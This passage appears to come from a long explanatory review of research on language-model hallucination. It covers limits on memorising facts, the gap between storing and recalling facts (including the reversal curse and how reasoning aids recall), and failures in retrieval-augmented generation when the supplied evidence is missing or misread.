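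Pan and colleagues tested the predicted order on biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, but made some people appear far more often than others. They divided the facts into four groups by frequency and trained models of different sizes. The smallest models reduced their loss only on the most frequent group, and larger models learned progressively rarer groups. Each model size had a frequency below which models failed to learn the facts, even after sufficient training. Larger models learned facts of the same frequency, so too little repetition alone can't explain these failures.

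In the toy world, where all 1,000 birthdays appear equally often, a model with 2,000 bits of memory has the same pretraining loss whether it stores 235 dates exactly or narrows down every date a little. If 200 of the people appear ten times as often as the others, storing their birthdays exactly gives a lower loss. The model then has room for 35 other birthdays, and its average loss is 2.3 bits per date, compared with 6.5 if it uses 2 bits for each person.

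The best such model still has to guess the other 765 dates. Limited memory can therefore lead to the same varied guesses as missing data, even though the training text contained the birthdays.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual accuracy also rises with model size and topic frequency across 16 existing models. This is weaker evidence about causes, because newer models tend to differ in both size and training data. The study also had to estimate each topic's frequency from the number of works listed in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, because it had no access to the training data.

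When many facts are equally common, a model may start to learn them all at about the same point. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* describes a result by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed biographies containing random facts with more complex text. A model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after long training, until their share of the mixture passed a critical level, above which the number it memorised rose rapidly.

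Comparing how much each bit of memory reduces loss suggests why. Suppose 10,000 equally common biographies together make up a share r of the training documents. A bit of memory used for any one of them reduces loss by an average of r/10,000 bits per document. If the least useful patterns the model has stored from the other text reduce loss by one millionth of a bit per document for each bit of memory, replacing them with biographies lowers the loss only when r is above 1%. Above that share, memorising any of the biographies is worthwhile, since all are equally common. A larger model has room for less useful patterns, so it should start memorising biographies at a lower share.

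### Dividing memory between rules and facts

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (October 2026), Xu and colleagues derive a bound on false positives from this competition. They begin with a world of arbitrary facts and no rules, where the same bound holds as in the toy world. With information measured in nats, the minimum false-positive rate is exp(−(R + h(a))/a), where a is the fact acceptance rate and R is the information per fact that the model's scores carry. At R = 2, or about 2.9 bits per fact, a model that accepts every true claim must accept at least 13.5% of the false ones. If it accepts only half of the true claims, the minimum falls to about 0.5%. R counts only the information in the scores, so the model's parameters might hold more.

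Xu and colleagues then add rules that let a model infer some facts from others. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first two are arbitrary facts, which Xu and colleagues call atomic. The third is a composite fact, which follows from them and a rule about family relationships.

They divide the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts:

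- what it has learned about the rules;
- what it remembers about atomic facts beyond what the rules reveal;
- what it retains about which true statements were in the training data.

The third part is called excess memorisation. If a model has stored the rule, that Bob is Alice's father, and who Bob's mother is, it can derive who Alice's grandmother is. Storing whether the training text also stated that answer adds no information about the family.

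If a model accepts every atomic fact, Xu and colleagues show that these parts must fit within its total budget C:

(rule information) + (excess memorisation) + n × log(1/f) ≤ C,

where n is the number of atomic facts and f is the false-positive rate for atomic claims. Suppose a model has 4,000 bits in total and accepts all 1,000 birthdays in the toy world. If it uses everything for birthdays, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 6.3%, or about 23 false dates per person. If rules take 2,000 bits, the minimum rises to 25%, or 91 dates. A further 500 bits of excess memorisation would raise it to 35%, or 129 dates.

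The theorem estimates the first two terms from the model's behaviour. Identifying one of 2^2,000 equally likely systems of rules without error requires at least 2,000 bits. The estimate of excess memorisation comes from how much worse the model does on composite facts it has not seen. It can be much lower than the true amount. If there are 1,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones, and the average loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.2 higher on the held-out ones, the theorem establishes only 29 bits of excess memorisation.

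Xu and colleagues also examine whether a better mixture of training data could remove the conflict. In their simplified model, every fact is a point on a line. Training sets a central point, and the model accepts any claim within a fixed distance of it. Atomic facts cluster in one place and composite facts in another, so adding composite facts moves the centre towards them and away from the atomic facts.

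The best mixture puts the centre between the two clusters, but the model must still accept a wide stretch of the line to cover both. If the clusters are 1 unit apart with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.71, a model that accepts 90% of each kind of fact also accepts at least 80% of the false claims it generates. A real network has far more than one adjustable number, so this example is weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice.

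### The knowledge-graph experiments

To look for the same conflict in transformers, Xu and colleagues built knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities connected by relations. They trained models of nine sizes, from 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters, to predict the last item in facts such as "Alice, father, Bob". The training data included all 24,704 atomic facts in the main graphs and some composite facts.

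To measure hallucination, the researchers set a threshold just low enough for every true fact, atomic or composite, to pass. They then replaced the last item of each atomic fact with each of the other entities in turn and counted how many of the resulting false claims also passed. With 32,768 entities, there were about 810 million false claims.

The first experiment used 4,096 rules and varied the share of composite facts in the training data from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share to keep false positives low, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. A smaller graph with 1,024 rules and 3,520 atomic facts gave similar results. In that graph, the larger models also inferred unseen composite facts almost perfectly over a wider range of mixtures.

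In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules while keeping the numbers of atomic and composite training facts the same. At a given model size, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false atomic claims than those that had to learn 16 or 256. The difference was smaller among larger models, some of which accepted no false claims.

Rules displacing facts from memory would produce this result, but the design allows other explanations. With equal numbers of atomic and composite facts in training, each rule had about 1,500 examples when there were 16 rules, but only about four when there were 6,400. The models may have had too few examples to learn some of the rules. That would also increase errors about atomic facts, because if a model gives even one composite fact a very low score, the threshold drops to that score and more false atomic claims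 pass it, however well the model remembers the atomic facts.

It is also unclear whether the models ran out of memory. Recording the last item of each atomic fact takes at most 15 bits, or about 370,000 bits for the whole graph. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could hold 1.3 million bits, though its real capacity may have been much lower because it had only one layer and almost all its parameters were in the tables that represent entities and relations. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much information the models retained about rules, atomic facts or training examples, and they describe the experimental evidence as qualitative.

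The theorem can't fill this gap because it bounds what a model can achieve with a given budget but doesn't predict how training will divide that budget. It also assumes that the model accepts every atomic fact, whereas a real model may forget some.

### Removing facts so that a model remembers more

If training divides a model's memory badly, training it on fewer facts might help it retain more of them. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that accuracy falls below what a model's capacity allows whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are much more common than the rest.

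In the toy world, this can happen even when the pretraining loss is as low as the memory permits. With 2,000 bits, the model that narrows down every birthday gives the right date for only about 11 of the 1,000 people, while the one that stores 235 birthdays exactly and guesses the rest gets about 237 right. When all the birthdays are equally common, the two models have the same pretraining loss, so pretraining doesn't favor the more accurate one. Removing the other 765 people from the training data would let the model store every remaining birthday exactly.

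Ye and colleagues use the training loss to choose which data to remove. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and gives more weight to rarer facts that the model can learn. On partly synthetic data, it raised accuracy to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with ordinary training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

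The comparison also suggests that the larger model used little of its capacity. It had about twelve times as many parameters as the small one, but with ordinary training it memorised only about 1.3 times as many facts. A shortage of parameters therefore probably doesn't explain most of the facts it missed. Those facts may not have appeared often enough in its training data, or training may have used its memory for something else.

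A model that remembers more facts can still invent the ones it lacks. Ye and colleagues report how many facts the model memorised, but not how it answers questions about the facts they removed from the training text. For the model, a removed birthday is the same as one the text never contained, so calibration would still lead it to produce false dates unless developers also taught it to abstain.

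## Retrieval from memory: facts stored but not recalled

A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact that it has memorised. For example, it may name the wrong venue when asked where the band Oasis played their first gig, but name the right one when completing the sentence about that gig from the band's Wikipedia article. Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, measured how common such errors are. They compare a fact missing from the model's parameters to an empty shelf, and a stored fact that the model can't recall to a lost key.

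A bigger model or more training text might help if the model never stored a fact. If it stored the fact but fails to recall it, post-training or extra computation when answering may help more.

### What counts as encoding and knowing

Outsiders can't inspect the parameters or training text of most leading models, so Calderon and colleagues define both terms by what a model does. Each fact in their study links two things in the order a Wikipedia article mentions them, such as Oasis and then the Boardwalk club. A direct question gives the first and asks for the second ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), while a reverse question does the opposite ("Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?").

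Two tests measure encoding. In both, the model sees the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear. It has to complete the sentence in one test and answer a direct question in the other. Four more tests measure knowledge without showing the article. Two use direct questions in different wordings, and two use reverse questions.

The model responds eight times to each test, and its grade is

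correct responses ÷ (correct responses + incorrect responses).

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. The model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four knowledge tests.

Calderon and colleagues ask the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They don't allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might use it to work out an answer it had not stored.

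The Oasis fact could fall into any of five profiles. Suppose a model completes the article's sentence correctly seven times out of eight, so it encodes the fact. If it passes all four questions without thinking, the profile is direct recall. Suppose instead that it passes the direct questions but names the wrong band on the reverse ones. If it passes all four with thinking, the profile is recall with thinking. If it still fails any, the profile is recall failure.

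The other two profiles apply to a model that fails both encoding tests. If it can't answer the four questions even with thinking, the profile is encoding failure. If thinking lets it answer them all, the profile is inference without encoding. For example, the model might remember that Oasis formed in Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk, and make an educated guess from those facts.

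### How much models store and how much they recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten questions about each. Six of the questions are the tests above, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts from Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions, and used web search to check them. The researchers discarded any fact with an ambiguous question, then collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models.

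The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6% |
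| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Thinking reduced these figures to 12% and 11%. About three-quarters of the facts that GPT-5 still did not know were ones it had encoded but failed to recall.

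Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, as expected if small models lack the capacity to store these facts. Recall failures, however, rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily get better at recalling them.

However, the last column of the table shows that the 27B model directly recalled 47% of the facts it encoded, compared with 6% for the 1B model. This suggests that recall failures became more common because the larger model had encoded many more facts, not because it was worse at recalling them. Larger models may store each fact more firmly, so that more facts pass the harder tests as well as the easy ones.

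### One success for encoding, four for knowledge

A gap between encoding and knowledge would appear even if the article made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the article, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99% of facts, but all four knowledge tests for only 66%. These figures are close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%.

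Calderon and colleagues chose these unequal standards deliberately. They argue that one success is enough to show a fact is stored, but that knowledge should not depend on how a question is worded or which way round it is asked.

About half of the reported gap between encoding and recall comes from requiring models to pass the reverse questions as well as the direct ones. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83%, both reverse questions for 74% and all four for 65%. If only the direct questions counted, the share of all facts that GPT-5 encodes but fails to recall without thinking would fall from 34% to about 16%, and the share for Gemini 3 Pro would fall from 26% to about 13%.

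The effect of wording is harder to judge. Half of the knowledge questions closely follow the article's wording, and half are phrased more naturally. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the two in 104 comparisons. But a model with similar average success on both may still fail on different facts under each wording. If it does, requiring correct answers to both also widens the gap.

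Calderon and colleagues also varied the pass mark. Even when a model had to be right 99% of the time, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking recovered more than 10% of them. The findings therefore don't depend on the 0.5 threshold. The imbalance remains, because a model still has to pass one test to count as encoding a fact and four to count as knowing it.

Flawed questions or grading probably explain little of the gap. The researchers examined all 237 facts on which four leading models each failed at least one question, and removed the 43 that had a poor question. They had a second model, GPT-5, regrade 4,160 responses, and it agreed with the original grader on 98.2%.

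### Could the article give the answer away?

If a model can infer a fact from the article's text, passing an encoding test doesn't show that the model has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against this. The text shown never contains the answer, and they instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to exclude answers that are easy to guess, such as "South Africa" after a mention of Johannesburg.

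The text also had to indicate what kind of answer was expected, which can make guessing easier. One example in the instructions describes Liam Broady as a "British professional" and rates "tennis player" as an excellent answer to test. A model that had never read about Broady could guess "tennis player" fairly often.

The results for small models suggest that few answers are obvious from the articles. Gemma 3 1B was given the same articles as the larger models but passed an encoding test for only 14% of the facts. A stronger model could still infer more answers from the same text. Testing models on articles about events after their training ended would give a better estimate of how many answers they can infer, because they could not have learned those facts in training.

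Partial memory makes the problem harder. Suppose the Oasis gig could have been at any of 1,024 equally likely venues, so the answer takes 10 bits to store. A model that stores 7 of those bits has narrowed the venues to eight, and suppose only one of these is in Manchester. The article says that the band formed in Manchester. If the model takes this as a hint about the gig, it gains the last 3 bits and completes the sentence correctly. It would then count as encoding the fact, although its parameters hold only part of the answer. Without the article, it might choose one of the other seven venues.

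In this example, the apparent recall failure is partly due to the model not having stored the whole answer. Thinking would help here too, if the model first wrote down that Oasis came from Manchester. The behavioural tests can't distinguish this case from one in which the model has stored the whole answer but doesn't recall it when asked the question.

### Facts from obscure pages

Calderon and colleagues found that the gap between popular and obscure facts was much wider in GPT-5's recall than in its encoding. They compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the obscure ones. When it answered without thinking first, it recalled 77.8% of the popular facts it had encoded and 52.9% of the obscure ones. Earlier researchers had often taken errors about rare facts as a sign of limited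 capacity.

GPT-5 failed to encode about 9% of the facts from the obscure pages, and encoded another 43% but did not directly recall them. Most of its errors when answering without thinking were failures of recall, at least by the strict four-question standard.

As facts become more obscure, encoding failures rise proportionally more than recall failures. GPT-5 failed to encode 9.3% of obscure facts and 1.6% of popular ones, an almost sixfold difference. Among the facts it had encoded, it failed to recall 47% of the obscure ones and 22% of the popular ones, about a twofold difference. If this pattern continues beyond Wikipedia, facts the model never encoded would account for a growing share of errors.

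Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia for WikiProfile partly because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. A model is therefore more likely to have stored a fact from even a little-read Wikipedia page than a birthday that appears once on a personal website. WikiProfile also contains few facts like birthdays, since only about 5% of its answers are dates and 3% are numbers. Its results show that stored facts can be hard to recall, but not that a model has stored Adam Kalai's birthday.

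### The reversal curse

GPT-5 failed only the reverse questions for about half of the encoded facts it didn't know without thinking. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this kind of failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

In the main experiment of "The Reversal Curse", Berglund et al. fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty facts put the name first and 30 others put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. Given a description, the largest model supplied the name 96.7% of the time if training had put the description first, but never if training had put the name first. In the latter case, the probability it gave to the right name was no higher than for a random name from the data.

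Changing the model's size, adding paraphrases and including other facts in both orders did not help. Berglund and colleagues also report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. But a model can easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt, so the problem is in how the model uses its memory.

They then tested GPT-4 on pairs of real celebrities and their parents. It named the parent in 79% of pairs, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs it had got right. Newer models do much better on WikiProfile's reverse questions, where GPT-5's deficit was 9 percentage points. The tests aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the smaller gap is that many real facts appear in training text in both orders, unlike the invented facts in the fine-tuning experiment.

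The way models are trained may explain this. When the text reads "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", training makes the title more likely after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, as it must to answer the reverse question, "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation with training methods that hide some words in a sentence and have the model restore them. In runs where they sometimes hid the name at the start of the fact, the models answered between 17% and 100% of reverse questions correctly, depending on the method and dataset. When they never hid that name, the rate was 0% on all three datasets where they could run the comparison.

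More training text does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute its persistence to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. They therefore train the model on each text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reverse questions.

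### Recognising an answer without producing it

Calderon and colleagues found that the reversal curse almost disappears in multiple-choice tests. When choosing among four answers, GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 90.7% of encoded facts and the direct questions for 86.0%. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models in this format, and results were similar for the other four. Models still had difficulty with open reverse questions when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

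They conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model can pass a multiple-choice test even if its memory works in only one direction. If Oasis is one of the four bands listed, the model can start from that name, recall that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and match this to the question. An open question doesn't name the band, so the model has no name to start from.

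A printed phone book has the same limitation. It lists numbers under names, so finding the owner of a number may mean reading every entry, even though the information is there. If someone suggests four possible owners, four quick look-ups are enough to check them. This analogy shows how Berglund and colleagues could find no trace of a reversed fact when a model had to produce the name, while Calderon and colleagues could find that models easily recognise reversed answers.

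Coda-Forno and colleagues give further reason to doubt that models store a fact as a single two-way association. In models that had learned to answer reverse questions, they found that the internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. A linear classifier could not use this difference to tell a fact's reverse from certain other facts, which in one type of model included unrelated ones. The models therefore seem to have learned each fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the tests could have missed a more complicated link.

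If a reverse question needs its own entry, "lost key" describes the failure only loosely. The fact is stored in the parameters, so compression has not destroyed it, and under Calderon and colleagues' definitions the error is one of recall. But the remedy may be to store the fact a second time, which could use more of the model's memory.

### How thinking helps

With thinking, reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts from 53% to 79% for obscure pages and from 78% to 94% for popular ones. On reverse questions, it raised recall from 74% to 93%, only 2 points below the model's result on direct questions.

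Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking might help a model answer correctly. It might make answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a stored answer. For example, the model might write about the early history of Oasis and so recreate some of the context in which the answer appeared in its training data.

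Luck is the least convincing of these explanations, because a model counts as knowing a fact only if it answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. To separate the other two, the researchers compared facts the models had encoded with facts they had not. Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. The researchers take the difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps recall, since a model could infer an answer from other facts without having stored it.

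The comparison favours encoded facts, however. For many of them, the model fails only the reverse questions, so thinking has to correct it in only one direction. If a model can't complete the sentence even with the article in front of it, it will probably fail the direct questions too, and thinking then has to correct all four answers. Calderon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may lack the related facts it would need to infer an answer it has not encoded. The numbers are also small. GPT-5 had neither encoded nor directly known roughly 100 of the facts (about 5%), and thinking recovered fewer than 20 of those.

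Recall and inference may also work together. To find the band whose first gig was at the Boardwalk, a model could list Manchester bands and check each one's first gig. Each check would recall a stored fact in its original direction, but choosing the candidates would take reasoning. This would explain why thinking almost closes the gap between direct and reverse questions.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps models reach answers they otherwise could not, even for simple questions that need no chain of logic. Their paper supports the general finding but is not an independent replication, because Gekhman and Eran Ofek worked on both studies. Gekhman and colleagues also found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. They improved accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning without hallucinated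 facts.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models' default reasoning is not their best for recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve it. The reasoning need not be logical or even make sense to a reader, as long as it brings up the stored fact.

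### Why a failed recall produces a false answer

Failing to recall a stored fact explains why a model doesn't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one. Someone who can't remember where Oasis first played can say so instead of naming the wrong venue.

WikiProfile can't show how often models would abstain. Its grades leave out responses that don't attempt an answer, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would pass. A model fails a question only if at least half of its graded responses are wrong, so every recall failure in the results involves false answers. Partly correct, unattempted and unverifiable responses together made up less than 5% of the total, but the instruction to reply with only a concise answer probably discouraged models from abstaining.

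Failed retrieval alone does not explain why a model names a venue anyway, but the calibration account does. A model that fits ordinary text will name one even when the question does not bring up the stored venue, because a venue's name usually follows such a question.

Accuracy scoring rewards guessing whenever a model has partial knowledge. Suppose a model correctly names the Boardwalk in three of eight attempts and names other clubs in the rest. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a failure to recall, but a guess still earns 0.375 points on average.

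Abstaining on stored facts can lose correct answers, unlike abstaining on facts the model never stored. If GPT-5 declined to answer whenever direct recall failed, it would avoid many false answers, but it would also give up the 21.5% of WikiProfile facts that it can recall with thinking. It would do better to think first and abstain only if that fails, though Calderon and colleagues note that it is still hard to tell when a model needs to think.

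## Retrieval from documents: missing evidence at the time of answering

A model that can't recall where Oasis first played could still answer correctly if the prompt included the band's Wikipedia article. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. If the model still answers wrongly, one possible reason is that the passages did not contain enough evidence.

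### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested a typical system on 609 news articles. The system works in four steps:

1. It cuts the articles into 6,296 passages of up to 256 tokens.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by their similarity to it.
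4. It copies the top-ranked passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

The ranking can miss evidence that does not resemble the question. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for the specifications of the server used in Project X. The project's documents may give only the server's ID, while the specifications are in another database. A single search for "Project X" then finds the ID but not the specifications.

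Banerjee and colleagues found that retrieval finds at least one of the passages a question needs much more often than it finds all of them. For example, if a question needs three passages and the system finds each one 85% of the time, independently, it finds at least one 99.7% of the time but all three only 61% of the time. Splitting documents into passages also separates the text from its title, authors and date, which makes it harder to answer a question about "the paper by Smith et al."

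Long documents make the search harder too. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people mark the pages that support each answer in thousands of real PDFs. The retrieval program ColPali placed 88% of these pages among its top three results in documents of up to 20 pages, but 79% in documents of 101 to 300 pages.

### When the context does not contain the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "404" error code is named after. A passage that names CERN is enough to answer it, while a passage explaining that a 404 error means a missing web page is relevant but does not help.

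*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human judgements of sufficiency on 93% of 115 examples.

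The table shows how five models, all now superseded, responded to these examples. The context was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
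| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models gave more wrong answers when the context was insufficient, as the missing-evidence explanation predicts. But the increase ranged from about 2 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every model abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context. Missing evidence makes a correct answer less likely, but models differ in how often they then abstain or invent an answer. The sufficient-context and insufficient-context groups are small and contain different questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

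Adding passages can also make a model less likely to abstain. On FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no documents and on 18.6% when given them. Much of this drop is desirable, because the documents were sufficient to answer 77% of the questions. Wrong answers based on insufficient documents are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval had failed. These may be harder, so the comparison could overstate the harm of adding passages.

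When the context was insufficient, the strongest models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly on three larger question sets. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these successes to facts the models had learned in training. Sometimes a passage supplied one missing step, or the model could guess between two options.

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from whether the context was sufficient and the language model's self-reported confidence. Abstaining when the predicted risk was high raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

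Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning only on correct answers eliminated abstention, so the 400 examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 1,600, which trained the model to answer.

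Another approach is to keep searching. The system that Rashtchian and Juan describe in a 2026 post checks a draft answer against the retrieved passages, lists what is missing and searches again. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even though it also had to choose which of four document collections to search. The post doesn't give the numbers of abstentions and false answers among the remaining responses.

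### Errors that remain when the right document is present

If missing evidence caused all hallucinations, giving a model the right pages would eliminate them. Sourati and colleagues tested this on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and complex page layouts. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, for four of the nine models they tested, with half credit for partly correct answers.

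| Model | No document | Three retrieved pages | Whole document | Correct pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score with the correct pages, but still lost 18.3 points. Replacing those pages with three retrieved ones lowered its score by a further 6.9 points. The scoring does not separate abstentions from false answers, so these losses are not hallucination rates. But some errors were clearly false statements. For example, the Gemini models often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

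Tables in financial reports were especially hard to read. GPT-5.4 answered 27.7% of questions about them correctly when given images of the correct pages, and 68.5% when Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the tables. The images already contained the information, so most of the extra errors without the typed copy came from misreading the images.

Banerjee and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about whether searching or reading is the main problem. Their documents were plain text, which is easier to read. In one test, they hid two related facts among unrelated ones in about 10,000 characters of text and asked a question that required both. Every leading model answered correctly and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time. Their comparison on the news articles used only 50 questions, and the models reading long texts always had the relevant articles, while the retrieval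 system had to find them. Whether searching or reading causes more errors therefore depends on the documents.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that models used supplied evidence much less reliably when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They cite earlier research showing that models perform worse on information in the middle of a long prompt than at either end, and that accuracy falls as prompts get longer, even when they contain the relevant passage.

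Smaller models often fail to use the evidence they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures by four models with up to 7 billion parameters, all in cases where the model had received a passage containing the answer. Even for the largest model, 61% of failures were outputs that had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals.

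A prompt can also contain documents that do not answer the question. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database, so that every fact in them was known, and asked 35 open-weight models about people, things or details that did not appear in them. Any specific answer was therefore invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle that length invented answers to more than 10%.

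At the shorter length, GLM 4.5 invented answers to 1.6% of the questions in one set of runs, and DeepSeek V3 to 29%. Both had the same documents, which contained no evidence for an answer, so the evidence can't explain the gap. Roig also found that the ability to find facts was distinct from the ability to avoid inventing them. The products built around models matter too. In a small test of 40 answers about a set of documents, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers from Google's NotebookLM and 6 of 15 from ChatGPT.

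### From a general explanation to yes-or-no judgements

Chlon and colleagues try to calculate how much evidence a reliable answer needs. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, had the subtitle *Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate*. According to its abstract, their framework "turns hallucinations into predictable compression failures". They attribute these failures to a shortage of evidence in the prompt, not of memory in the parameters.

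In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chlon and colleagues make a narrower claim. The new subtitle refers to "evidence-grounded binary adjudication", meaning yes-or-no judgements based on supplied evidence, such as whether a passage supports a claim, whether a multiple-choice answer is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests. They now state that the theory doesn't cover free text unless it can be checked in some way, and they write in their lay summary that the goal is "not to solve all hallucination in open-ended generation".

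This change excludes many cases that the first version seemed to explain. When a user asks for Kalai's birthday without supplying a document, there is no evidence to measure and usually no way to check the answer. The theory can still describe how far the model is from the right date, but it doesn't explain why the model gives a date.

### The lower bound on the evidence budget

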